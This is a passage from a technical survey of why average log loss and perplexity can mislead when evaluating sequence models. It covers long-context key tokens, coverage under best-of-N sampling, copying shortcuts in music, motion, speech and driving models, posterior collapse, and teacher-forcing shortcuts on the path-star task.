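To be selected, a token must be at least 7.4 times as probable with the full context, a gain of 2 nats. Its probability with the full context must also exceed 0.135, which excludes tokens that remain hard to predict. With the best thresholds, these two measurements identified LongEval's answer tokens with 98.2 per cent accuracy. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10 per cent of tokens gained more than 2 nats from the long context.

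LongPPL is perplexity computed on the key tokens alone. Fang and colleagues calculated it for a range of models on 50 government reports and compared it with the models' scores on three long-context benchmarks. Lower perplexity should go with higher scores, so the ideal correlation is −1.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.97 | −0.85 | −0.83 |

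Qwen2-72B-Instruct selected the key tokens. Selection by the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B also gave a strong correlation with LongBench scores, so the result does not seem to depend on using a very capable model. However, *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that LongPPL was unstable, and sometimes extremely large, on texts with fewer than ten key tokens. LongPPL also has little benefit on short texts. In a comparison of methods for step-by-step reasoning, *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.82 for ordinary perplexity and only about 0.6 for LongPPL.

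### When a more accurate model has a higher loss

Fang and colleagues blame the averaging and defend log loss itself. Veličković and colleagues agree that averaging is harmful, but argue that log loss can also rank models wrongly on a single prediction, because it combines accuracy with confidence.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, is right a fraction $a$ of the time, and always gives its chosen answer the same probability $c$. Its expected loss is

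$-a \ln c - (1-a) \ln(1-c)$

| Accuracy | Confidence | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.500 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 0.551 |
| 91% | 0.999 | 0.623 |

Log loss here ranks the models in the reverse order of their accuracy. Veličković and colleagues plot curves of equal perplexity to show how much accuracy a model must gain, or can lose, when its confidence changes. A model that is 90 per cent accurate at a confidence of 0.6 could become 77 per cent accurate at a confidence of 0.8 and still lower its loss. At a confidence of 0.999, it would need an accuracy of just over 92 per cent to keep its loss the same.

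Whether this is a flaw depends on how people use the model. The first model in the table is perfectly calibrated, meaning its accuracy equals its confidence. That helps someone who bets on its probabilities, but not someone who reads only its top answer. In this simple setting, a designer can remove the conflict by adjusting each model's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out data. The losses then become 0.500, 0.325 and 0.303, which puts the models in order of accuracy.

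Such an adjustment may not carry over to unfamiliar inputs. Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits contained an odd number of 1s, and saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) every 100 steps. On new strings of familiar lengths, log loss and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94 across checkpoints. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the highest losses. This is only one task, and the researchers chose it because Transformers perform badly on it at new lengths, but the result is still a reason not to pick a checkpoint by its loss on data unlike the training data.

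### Coverage and the distribution behind the mean

Many systems now generate several responses and keep the best one, a method called best-of-N sampling. A programmer can run twenty candidate programs through a set of tests, for example. The model then only has to give a good response enough probability to turn up among the N samples. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with the coverage profile:

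$\mathrm{Cov}_N = P\left[\frac{p_{data}(y \mid x)}{p_{model}(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is a whole response drawn from the data. The formula gives the share of responses that the model makes at least N times less probable than they are in the data. Despite its name, the coverage profile measures misses, so lower is better.

Taking logarithms relates the coverage profile to the loss. Let $L$ be the logarithm of the ratio in the formula. The mean of $L$ is the KL divergence of the model from the data, and $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the probability that $L$ is at least $\ln N$. The coverage profile therefore describes the whole distribution of $L$, while the KL divergence gives only its mean.

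Consider two models on prompts that each have a single correct response. The first gives the correct response a probability of 0.135 on every prompt. The second gives it a probability of 1 on 80 per cent of prompts and 0.000045 on the rest. Both have an average KL divergence of 2 nats. With one sample per prompt, the first succeeds 13.5 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent. With a hundred samples, the first almost always succeeds, while the second still succeeds on only about 80 per cent of prompts.

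A low KL divergence does guarantee some coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that

$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{KL(data, model)}{\ln N - 1 + 1/N}$

but the divergence here is for the whole response, and it usually grows with length. An excess of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a thousand tokens. To guarantee that the model misses at most 10 per cent of responses, the formula would then require more than $10^{43}$ samples.

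### Lower loss with fewer successes

Chen and colleagues also made the two measures move in opposite directions. They trained a Transformer to find paths through graphs with eight intermediate layers of four nodes each. Every graph had four valid paths, and the training data always used one of them. One rule determined the choice in 90 per cent of graphs, and the opposite rule determined it in the rest. Each graph contained enough information to tell which rule applied, but working it out was too hard for the model.

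KL divergence fell throughout training. Coverage was best partway through, when the model handled both kinds of graph about equally well, and then worsened as the model increasingly favoured the common kind. KL divergence and coverage predicted success within N samples about equally well when N was small, but coverage predicted it better when N was large.

A simplified calculation shows how a model's loss can improve while its success rate over several samples falls. Suppose 90 per cent of graphs require one rule and 10 per cent require another, and the model cannot tell which applies. At first it follows each rule with probability 0.5, and its loss on the choice is 0.693 nats. Further training moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the loss to 0.325, the lowest possible without knowing which rule applies. The chance of success with one sample rises from 50 to 82 per cent. With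 ten samples it falls from 99.9 to 96.5 per cent, because the model now often fails ten times in a row on the rarer kind of graph.

### Why next-step training still tends to give coverage

The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* shows that the next-step prediction model with the lowest training loss can have good coverage even when its KL divergence is very large. If the model makes a training example at least N times less probable than the data distribution does, that example adds at least $\ln N$ to the gap between their losses. Gains on other examples cannot make up for many such misses, so a model with poor coverage is unlikely to have the lowest training loss.

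KL divergence lacks this robustness because a single missing possibility can dominate it. Suppose one response in a thousand is of a kind absent from the training set, and the model gives that kind a probability of 0. The KL divergence is then infinite, even though the model misses only 0.1 per cent of responses. Chen and colleagues saw a milder version of this in graphs with 8, 16 and 24 intermediate layers, where KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to path length while coverage stayed about the same.

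The theorem assumes that the model can match the data distribution exactly and that training reaches the lowest training loss the model can achieve. The path-finding model with two rules met neither condition, which is why its coverage could get worse. For a simplified linear model, Chen and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient descent can give worse coverage on longer sequences, and that limiting the size of each update removes this dependence on length. Coverage of the data is only useful if the data contains good responses. If one in ten of the data's answers to a question is correct, a model that matches the data perfectly still needs about ten samples to produce one correct answer.

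### Does pretraining loss predict later performance?

Developers rarely use a language model straight after pretraining, the long first stage of next-step prediction. They train it further for particular tasks, and they want to use the pretraining loss to judge which model will do best.

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), Liu, Xie and colleagues trained models on artificial text generated from known distributions, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train until the models nearly reached it. Accuracy on later tasks kept rising after the loss had stopped falling, and larger models beat smaller ones at almost the same loss. Most of these models filled in masked words instead of predicting the next one, and models of real text are much further from the minimum loss. The experiments therefore show that models with nearly equal losses can differ in ability,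 but not how often this happens in practice.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the others, performance jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. The text used to measure the loss also mattered. On a question-answering task, models trained on one web corpus looked better than models trained on another when loss was measured on ordinary web text, but worse when it was measured on computer code.

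Two of the same researchers, Lourie and Cho, take a more favourable view in a later paper with colleagues, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). They rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities when they have the same loss, even if their sizes, architectures or tokenizers differ. This is compatible with the 39 per cent figure, because two models with equal loss can perform equally well on a task even if nobody could have predicted their performance from smaller models. The finding is harder to reconcile with the work of Liu and colleagues, whose models had the same data and loss but different results. That conflict may arise only very near the minimum, where the loss can hardly fall any further even if the model improves.

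Even with fixed data, a comparison of small models can mislead if the designer has not tuned the models' training settings. In the 2026 paper, the usual relationship between model size and loss did not appear after 4 settings were tried per size, and estimating it accurately took 256. In the smallest models, with 4 million parameters, only 7.9 per cent of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million.

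More pretraining can also make a model harder to adapt. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) calls this "catastrophic overtraining" and shows it in several models of different sizes and architectures. Its theoretical analysis suggests that the damage is worst when the later task differs greatly from pretraining. It is still unclear how much the optimiser, the data and the training objective each contribute. A designer who plans further training should therefore keep earlier checkpoints and try adapting several of them.

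### Choosing what to report and which model to keep

The easiest precaution is to report the loss separately for different types of step. For example, a driving model's results can separate junctions from straight road, and a language model's can separate names and numbers from everything else. This requires labels for the steps but no new training. Reporting loss by position in the sequence also helps, and would expose the noise mixture at its first token.

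The designer should mark the decisive steps before seeing any results, because afterwards it is easy to choose a breakdown that favours the preferred model. For each type of step, the designer should report both the mean loss and how often the model's most probable output is wrong, since the models in the first table differ completely on the second measure. Rare steps need a larger test set, because a figure based on a handful of cases is unreliable.

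The designer can also give important steps more weight in training. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) suggests that equal weights may be one reason models struggle with long contexts. Fang and colleagues tried weighting each token by how much more probable the long context made it, up to a factor of 5. In their most successful experiment, LongEval accuracy after 200 training steps was 46 per cent instead of 24. Gains on other benchmarks and in other settings were often much smaller, and the method needed about 80 per cent more computation per step.

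Weighting the loss can distort the model's probabilities, however. Log loss remains a proper scoring rule if the weight depends only on the context, but if the weight depends on which token came next, as in Fang and colleagues' method, the true probabilities no longer minimize the loss. For example, if two tokens are equally likely and one has five times the weight of the other, the loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 5/6 and 1/6. Such weights may be acceptable for a model that only has to retrieve the right answer, but they are a poor choice for one whose probabilities people rely on.

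The most direct way to choose between checkpoints is to measure success on the task, with the same decoding rule and number of samples that will be used in practice. This takes a lot of compute, and the results are noisy. A success rate of 50 per cent on 100 test problems has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is too large to separate checkpoints that differ by 2 or 3 points. Loss is far more precise, so it is still useful for monitoring training and discarding clearly bad checkpoints.

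If the system will use many samples, the designer can select for coverage instead. The coverage formula requires the true probabilities, which nobody knows, so Chen and colleagues compare checkpoints with each other in a tournament. For each checkpoint and rival, they count the held-back responses to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability as the checkpoint does. They select the checkpoint whose highest count against any rival is lowest. In the experiment with two rules, this method selected a better checkpoint for repeated sampling than selecting by lowest KL divergence did. The simplest version uses only the probabilities the designer already computes for the loss.

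## Models that copy the last step or ignore their input

Sequences recorded at short intervals change little from one step to the next. A model can therefore reach a low loss by repeating the last step, or by extending the recent pattern without using the text, destination or traffic light that should determine what comes next. These shortcuts fail mainly at the few steps where something changes, which have little effect on the average loss.

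A designer can look for such shortcuts before training. For each input the model will receive, such as the last step, the last change or the position in the bar, the designer writes the simplest rule that uses only that input and scores the rule on the recordings. A rule is dangerous if it scores well but would fail the task in free running.

### How the time grid rewards copying

In a melody made only of quarter notes, each note fills four steps on a grid of sixteenth notes. If the pitch changes with every note, the rule "repeat the last step" is right on three of the four steps and wrong when a new note starts, so it scores 75 per cent. The same rule scores 87.5 per cent on a grid twice as fine and 0 per cent on a grid with one step per note.

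The same happens with log loss. Suppose the melody uses 13 pitches, and a copier gives the last pitch a probability equal to how often it repeats, then divides the rest equally among the other 12.

| Grid | Accuracy of copying | Loss per step | Loss per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step per note | 0% | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Sixteenth notes | 75% | 1.18 | 4.73 |
| Thirty-second notes | 87.5% | 0.69 | 5.50 |

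The copier's loss per step falls as the grid gets finer, although it predicts the music no better. Its loss per note rises, because it cannot predict when a note will end and has to split its probability between holding and changing the note at more steps. A model that predicted the rhythm perfectly but ignored the order of pitches would have a loss of 2.48 nats per note on every grid. Designers who compare models on different grids should therefore use the loss per note or per second.

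The copier holds its first note for ever with greedy decoding on either of the finer grids. Random sampling gives notes of the right average length, but on the sixteenth-note grid only about 11 per cent of them last exactly four steps.

In *A Study on LSTM Networks for Polyphonic Music Sequence Modelling*, Ycart and Benetos (2017) found this effect in real piano music. They trained small recurrent networks to predict which of 88 keys would sound at the next step, and scored them by F-measure, which combines the share of predicted notes that are right with the share of actual notes predicted (1 is perfect). The networks reached 0.966 with steps of 10 milliseconds, but the best reached only 0.601 with steps of a sixteenth note.

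The sixteenth-note networks scored lower but had learned more about music. At points where notes could change, they gave small probabilities to notes in the right scale. Ycart and Benetos concluded that the 10-millisecond networks did little more than smooth their input. Using these networks to clean up an automatic transcription of a Chopin prelude raised the F-measure only from 0.455 to 0.460 at best. They filled in a few isolated gaps but added no missing notes. The sixteenth-note networks made the transcription worse, despite having learned more about music. All the networks had been trained on clean musical scores, without the errors a transcription system makes.

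Garcia-Valencia (2020), in *Cross entropy as objective function for music generative models*, judged log loss more favourably. He saved a network at five points in training, as its loss fell from 4.68 to 1.60, and had each saved version continue the same four notes with thirty more. The melodies became less random and more coherent. About 80 per cent of the improvement in loss came in the first 750 of 40,000 training steps, but only the last version produced a melody that was coherent throughout.

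This test is too small to support the researcher's conclusion that log loss works "perfectly fine" for melodies. It used one opening and one generated melody per checkpoint, and he judged the melodies himself. It also compared a trained network only with less trained versions of itself. The network predicted the next note, so repeating the last step would have gained much less than it does on Ycart and Benetos's 10-millisecond grid.

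### Motion models that lost to a frozen pose

In motion capture, a body hardly moves between frames, so the obvious trivial rule is to predict that it will stay still. *On human motion prediction using recurrent neural networks* (Martinez, Black and Romero, 2017) compared this "zero-velocity" rule with three published networks on Human 3.6M, a large collection of recorded movements. The table gives the mean joint-angle error for predictions 400 milliseconds ahead.

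| Method | Walking | Eating | Smoking | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERD | 1.78 | 1.80 | 2.42 | 2.76 |
| LSTM-3LR | 1.47 | 1.46 | 2.16 | 2.23 |
| SRNN | 1.30 | 1.46 | 2.08 | 1.93 |
| Hold the last pose | 1.15 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| Martinez and colleagues' network | 0.81 | 0.76 | 1.15 | 1.09 |

The frozen pose beat all three published networks on every activity. The gap was even wider at 80 milliseconds, where the frozen pose had an error of 0.31 on the discussion activity and the best network had 1.22. The networks did worse because their first predicted frame jumped away from the last real one instead of copying it. Researchers had been comparing the networks with each other, which could not reveal that all three did worse than copying.

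Martinez and colleagues made their network predict the change in pose, which they added to the previous pose. An output of zero then holds the pose, so the network no longer has to learn to reproduce it. They also trained one network on all activities and fed it its own predictions during training. The network beat the frozen-pose baseline on walking and eating but lost to it on smoking and discussion.

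The network with these low errors also settled into an average pose when it ran for longer. An earlier version without the added changes moved more plausibly over two seconds, even though its error on discussion motions at 400 milliseconds was 1.90. The researchers concluded that a measure that assumes a single right answer does not suit long motion forecasts, since people can move in many ways.

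Later researchers adopted the frozen pose as a standard comparison. *Predicting Long-Term Skeletal Motions by a Spatio-Temporal Hierarchical Recurrent Network* (2019) again found that the frozen pose beat the three older networks. *PVRED* (2019), a model that uses both positions and velocities, beat the frozen pose on walking, with an error of 0.53 against 1.26 one second ahead, but was barely better on jumping, at 1.75 against 1.77. *Socially and Contextually Aware Human Motion and Pose Forecasting* (2020) added two more trivial rules, one in which the body keeps its pose but travels at a constant velocity, and another in which the joints also keep moving at their last velocity.

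### When recent steps make the input seem unnecessary

Many models take an input besides the earlier steps, such as the text that a speech synthesizer must read aloud. This input may determine the whole output but barely lower the average loss.

Suppose a sentence has ten words, each chosen from 1,000 equally likely ones. The text contains 10 × ln 1000 = 69 nats of information, so giving it to an ideal speech model can lower the total log loss by at most 69 nats. Three seconds of speech, stored as one frame of 80 numbers every 12.5 milliseconds, contain 19,200 numbers, so the loss falls by at most 0.0036 nats per number. Without the text, the model can still predict most of each frame from the frame before, but it has no way to produce the right sentence.

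#### Latent codes that carry nothing

The clearest case is the variational autoencoder, a model with two parts. The encoder turns a sentence $x$ into a probability distribution over codes, $q(z \mid x)$, and the decoder writes a sentence from a code $z$ drawn from it. The designer hopes that the code will capture the topic or style of the whole sentence. Training minimizes

$KL(q(z \mid x),\, p(z)) + E[-\ln p(x \mid z)]$

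The first term penalizes using the code, and it is zero when the encoder produces the same standard distribution $p(z)$ for every sentence. The second term is the decoder's loss on the sentence. If the decoder also receives the true previous words, it can predict the next one fairly well without the code. The solution with the lowest total loss is then often a code that contains no information about the sentence, a failure known as posterior collapse.

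Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, found that almost all ordinary training runs collapsed. They tried two remedies. One sets the weight of the first term to zero at the start of training and gradually raises it to 1. The other, word dropout, replaces some of the previous words the decoder sees with a marker for an unknown word. The table shows their losses per test sentence of newspaper text, either with both remedies or with the previous words completely hidden.

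| | Decoder sees previous words | Decoder sees none |
|---|---|---|
| Loss without a code | 100 | 135 |
| Decoder's loss with a code | 99 | 110 |
| Price of the code | 2 | 15 |
| Total loss with a code | 101 | 125 |

When the decoder sees previous words, using the code adds 2 nats to the loss and reduces the rest of the loss by 1, but when it sees none, the code adds 15 and reduces the rest by 25. Hiding the words therefore makes the code worth using, but the total loss is much higher than that of an ordinary language model. The totals with a code are upper bounds on the true loss, so this comparison slightly disadvantages the autoencoder.

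Bowman and colleagues treated collapse largely as a difficulty of training, since early codes carry little information and the decoder learns to do without them. Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, argued that a perfect optimiser would usually produce it too. They showed that

expected loss ≥ entropy of the data + $E[KL(q(z \mid x),\, p(z \mid x))]$

Here $p(z \mid x)$ is the exact distribution of codes that could have produced the sentence under the model. An encoder can rarely match it exactly, so using the code usually adds to the loss. If the decoder ignores the code, $p(z \mid x)$ is just $p(z)$, which the encoder can easily match. A decoder that can model the data without the code can then bring the loss down to the entropy of the data.

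Their remedy is to limit the decoder's input. For example, an image decoder that receives only a few neighbouring pixels can model texture, but it needs the code for the shapes of objects. The designer has to decide in advance what counts as local detail. *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) adds an auxiliary target that the code helps represent, so the decoder doesn't have to be weakened. In that design, using the code is optimal however strong the decoder is.

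Collapse can happen even when the decoder does not see earlier steps. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived a threshold for it. The code collapses when the noise variance that the decoder assumes in its output exceeds the data's variance in the direction where the data vary most. If that largest variance is 4, a decoder that assumes a noise variance of 5 treats all the variation as noise. Li and colleagues therefore also reject the view that collapse is only a failure of optimisation. According to *λ-VAE* (2026), collapse still occurs to some degree in most practical training runs.

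#### Speech that skips and repeats words

Speech synthesizers such as Google's Tacotron generate sound frame by frame from a text and the previous frames. *Maximizing Mutual Information for Tacotron* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) argued that such a model can get a small training error by copying the previous frame and ignoring the text. In practice the model usually learns to use the text, but not reliably, so it sometimes skips or repeats words.

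They measured how well copying would work by the distance between the frame the model sees and the frame it must predict. The distance was 0.289 with frames 5 milliseconds apart, and 0.751 with frames 12.5 milliseconds apart and five predicted at a time. They argued that Tacotron works largely because choices like spacing frames further apart and predicting several at a time make copying harder.

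They also tried dropping a fifth of the previous frames during training, and adding a speech recogniser that tries to recover the text from the predicted sound. The recogniser's loss is part of the training loss, so it directly penalizes sound that doesn't match the text. The table shows the share of test sentences with errors.

| Training | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Two frames at a time | 16% | 17% |
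| with dropped frames | 15% | 12% |
| with the recogniser | 10% | 5% |
| with both | 5% | 4% |
| Five frames at a time | 10% | 7% |

Listeners rated the four two-frame versions about equally natural. Predicting five frames at a time is the simplest remedy, but in earlier work on Tacotron it sounded worse than predicting two. The recogniser avoids this loss of quality but requires training a second network. With about 100 test sentences, a difference between 5 and 10 per cent is about five sentences, so the order of the closest entries is uncertain.

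Other designers changed how the model moves through the text. *A Survey on Neural Speech Synthesis* (2021) describes systems that explicitly predict the duration of each sound, and others that do not generate frames one after another. *Robust and Unbounded Length Generalization in Autoregressive Transformer-Based Text-to-Speech* (2024) reports that having the model track its position in the text eliminated repeated and dropped words.

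Recent systems read ordinary text aloud well but still often say repeated words the wrong number of times. *Repetition, Not Length* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on sentences such as "The dog was very … big", with the middle word repeated up to 32 times. Each sentence had a control of the same length in which no word immediately followed itself. With six or more repetitions, the models said the word the right number of times in 18.2 per cent of cases, while they got 94.3 per cent of the controls right. Putting a comma or "and" between the repetitions did not help.

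Borodin and colleagues' results suggest that keeping track of position in the text matters, but they don't show that the models ignore the text in favour of recent sound. Copying is a possible explanation, because the sound just before the seventh "very" is much like the sound before the sixth and gives little information about position. But F5-TTS, which does not generate sound step by step, also failed, with 25.6 per cent right against 85.6 per cent for the controls. VITS, which predicts a duration for each token, did about equally badly on both kinds of sentence, with 65.6 and 58.9 per cent right. Borodin and colleagues could still read the requested count from the models' internal states when the speech came out wrong, and they leave the cause open.

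### Drivers and robots that repeat their last action

Behavioural cloning trains a controller to predict what a human or other expert did in each recorded situation. Experts usually keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so the last action is an excellent predictor of the next one.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with a camera that shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Suppose the driver brakes for two seconds, recorded at ten steps per second. The rule "brake if the light is on" is right on 19 of the 20 braking steps. It misses the first, when the driver reacts to a pedestrian. On the road, a model that follows this rule never starts to brake, so the light never comes on. A model trained without a view of the dashboard would have to learn from the pedestrian.

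The researchers tested this in simple control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the model's input. In Pong, the model with this extra information had a lower loss on held-out recordings but scored fewer points when it played. They also cite driving experiments by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A model that saw its past positions had a better validation score than one that didn't (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it drove a shorter distance (145 units against 269) and had about twice as many collisions. The validation score is labelled "perplexity" in the published table, though ordinary perplexity cannot be below 1.

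#### Cars that stay stopped

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports a version of the problem that can occur without a record of past actions. The model drove a simulated car using a camera image and the car's speed. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary at the next step, so the model associated zero speed with not accelerating. The car stopped at a red light and then failed to start moving when the light changed. The paper calls this the inertia problem.

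The share of test drives that failed in this way increased as the training set grew from 2 to 100 hours, and training on 10 hours gave the best overall results in most conditions. The extra hours contained many more ordinary stops but not enough variety.

Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input, which the car needs to know whether to brake, and trained the part of the network that processes images to predict the speed as well. This encourages that part to represent visible cues such as traffic lights and free road. In an unfamiliar town and weather, success rose from 66 to 90 per cent on empty streets, from 54 to 56 per cent in regular traffic, and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic. Some cars still got stuck. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) added a loss for predicting whether to stop or go. This almost eliminated drives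 that ran out of time, but a few cars still failed to restart at traffic lights.

#### Is copying the right diagnosis?

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) named the "copycat problem", in which a policy infers its past actions from a history of observations and repeats them. The paper proposes adversarial training to stop the policy from relying on its last action. This worked well on six control tasks with simple numerical inputs, but made no significant difference with images.

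*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) proposes nearly the opposite remedy, which is to train a robot's policy to predict past actions together with future ones. It argues that modern policies otherwise lose the connection between them. Both diagnoses could be right for different models, since a policy can depend too much or too little on its past actions. *BPP* (2026) adds that copying is not the only danger, because a long history contains many other patterns irrelevant to the task.

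*Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence. Policies that saw a history of 24 earlier steps had a lower loss and a smaller error in their actions, yet could perform worse on the task. A shortage of data was not the cause, because Park and Levine built a simulator that generates fresh, humanlike demonstrations of robot tasks throughout training. They mention copying as one explanation. Another is that a longer input can differ from the training data in more ways once the policy acts for itself. Their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

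They also trained policies on inputs that contained the same information and differed only in the scale of each number. The policies had almost indistinguishable losses, but their success rates differed substantially. So even a loss measured on unlimited data may not show which parts of the input a policy relies on.

Testing a planner on recorded drives has the same weakness. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) cites earlier work in which a simple network that relied on the car's own state beat far more elaborate planners. The paper introduces a benchmark that keeps the first second of a drive the same but changes the destination, so the planner must turn or change lanes where the recorded driver went straight. A planner that only extrapolates from past movement cannot reach all of these destinations.

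### What each remedy costs

A coarser grid reduces the reward for copying, but it also discards detail. A sixteenth-note grid cannot place triplets exactly, and fitting audio to it requires finding the beat first, which can introduce errors. The alternative is event encoding, in which each element is a note with a pitch and a duration. Copying the last pitch then scores zero in the example melody, but copying the last duration is always right, so the designer must list the shortcuts again for each new representation. Robot designers use a related method called action chunking, in which the policy predicts a series of actions and carries them out before receiving a new observation. In two of Park and Levine's tasks, chunks of 25 actions worked where single actions almost completely failed, though a robot using chunks reacts late to unexpected changes.

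Training a network to predict the change from the last step, instead of the next value itself, helps it continue without a jump. It does not discourage copying, because a predicted change of zero has the same squared error as repeating the last value. The designer can add a separate loss term to discourage copying, but has to check what that term rewards. *Enhanced Memory Network* (2021), a model of melodies with a special symbol for holding a note, adds a term meant to stop that symbol from dominating. The published term is one minus the cosine similarity between the network's successive internal states. Minimizing it makes those states more alike, which seems to be the opposite of the intended effect.

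Hiding history does little harm if the task doesn't need it. The designer can remove it altogether or, as in one driving system that Zhou and colleagues describe, hide the car's past positions in half of the training examples. De Haan and colleagues found that a more selective method worked better. They trained one policy with random subsets of its inputs hidden, then used rewards from the environment or answers from an expert to find the subset that worked best. This requires letting an imperfect policy act or having an expert available. The harm from removing history is easy to underestimate because, as *BPP* points out, much of robot learning is tested on tasks that don't require memory. A robot searching a set of drawers, for example, needs history to know which ones it has already searched.

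Limiting the decoder forces information into the code, but it raises the loss if the limit excludes something the code cannot supply. It is safer to first measure how much the model depends on its input, because this leaves the model unchanged. For a speech model, the designer computes the loss on a recording with the right text and again with the text of another recording. If the two losses are equal, the model is ignoring the text. A small difference is harder to interpret, because even in an ideal speech model the right text lowers the loss per predicted number very little. The designer should then have the model generate speech from its own previous outputs, using different texts, and check whether a speech recogniser can tell which text the model was given.

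### Reporting the trivial score

Designers should report every loss alongside the loss of the best trivial predictor. For melodies and motion, this may be a rule that repeats the last step or continues the last change. For a model that takes text or a latent code as input, it is the same model trained without that input, as in Bowman and colleagues' comparison of 100 nats with 101. For a driving model, it is a rule that repeats the last action. Designers should choose the best predictor using the training or validation data, so that the comparison on the test data is fair.

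For errors such as those in the motion table, a convenient summary is

skill = 1 − (model's error / trivial predictor's error)

Martinez and colleagues' network has a skill of 0.30 on walking and −0.05 on discussion. SRNN, the best older network on walking, has a skill of −0.13 there. For log loss, the difference in nats per note or per second is easier to interpret than a ratio, because the entropy of the data keeps the lowest achievable loss above zero.

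A model can have positive skill and still copy nearly everywhere, if it improves slightly on a few easy steps. When scoring different types of step separately, the designer should therefore include the steps where the recording changes. The melody copier is always wrong on those steps, whatever the grid. For a driving model, they include the moments when the driver first brakes and when the car moves off again.

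## Shortcuts created by showing the model the correct answer so far

Copying the last step gives a low loss because recordings change slowly. Teacher forcing can create a different shortcut, even in data where every step is new. It shows the model the correct answer so far, which in some tasks reveals nearly all of the rest, so the model can learn to continue an answer without learning how to begin one.

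### A roundabout with five exits

A driver looking for an address reaches a roundabout with five exits. Each exit leads to a road without junctions, and one of these roads ends at the address. The driver has to choose the right exit, but after that only has to follow the road.

Bachmann and Nagarajan turned this situation into a test called the path-star task. It uses a graph with a start node in the centre and several arms of equal length. The model receives the graph's connections in shuffled order, followed by the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm. It must write out the path from start to goal.

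Suppose one arm runs 7→3→9→4 and the other runs 7→5→2→8. The start is 7 and the goal is 8, so the answer is 7, 5, 2, 8. It is easy to find by working backwards, because only 2 leads to 8, only 5 leads to 2, and only 7 leads to 5.

Teacher forcing gives the model an even easier way to predict most of the answer. When the model predicts the third node, it has already been given 7 and 5, so it only needs to find the connection that begins with 5. The same lookup gives the last node. The model needs the goal only to choose 5, because two connections begin with 7. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

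### How good a guess looks

In a graph with five arms of five nodes each, counting the shared start node, a model might follow connections perfectly but give each of the five possible first steps a probability of 0.2. Its loss would be ln 5 = 1.609 nats on that step and 0 on the other four tokens.

| | Arms of 5 nodes | Arms of 20 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss per token | 0.322 | 0.080 |
| Correct tokens under teacher forcing | 84% | 96% |
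| Correct paths | 20% | 20% |

Lengthening the arms improves the model's scores, although it still finds the correct path only one time in five. It would score the same if it had never been shown the goal.

A model with a loss of 0 on new graphs would solve the task, but training does not get there.

### Why the first choice stays hard

Once a model has learned to follow connections, it gives the later nodes probabilities close to 1, so their gradients almost vanish. The model could have learned from those nodes to trace the arm back from the goal, but it can now predict them by looking up the next connection, and only the first choice still requires tracing back.

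The gradient on the first choice is large but gives little guidance. To find the right arm, the model must carry out several lookups in a row, and a mistake in any of them leaves it with an arbitrary node. Suppose there are ten candidate operations for each of five steps. Only one of the 100,000 combinations has all five steps right, and the rest, even those with four right, do no better than guessing. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the search therefore grows exponentially with the length of the arm.

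The paper acknowledges an exception to the exponential argument. Every step of the path-star task uses the same operation, finding the node before the current one, so a model biased toward reusing a single operation would have only ten candidates to try. The argument therefore explains why the task could be hard but does not prove that it must be.

### What the experiments found

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained each model on 200,000 graphs of one shape, with node labels drawn from 100 numbers, and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. They used GPT-Mini, a small Transformer trained from scratch; GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI language model already trained on text; and Mamba, a recurrent model rather than a Transformer. They aimed for perfect accuracy on the training graphs, and trained the models that needed less compute for up to 500 passes through the data in case the solution emerged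 late.

On new graphs with $d$ arms, all three models found the correct path about one time in $d$. On graphs with five arms of five nodes, GPT-Mini found it 19.1 per cent of the time, GPT-2 Large 19.4 and Mamba 20.2. The models had memorised the first choice for each training graph without learning how to make that choice. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for GPT-2 Large under four kinds of training.

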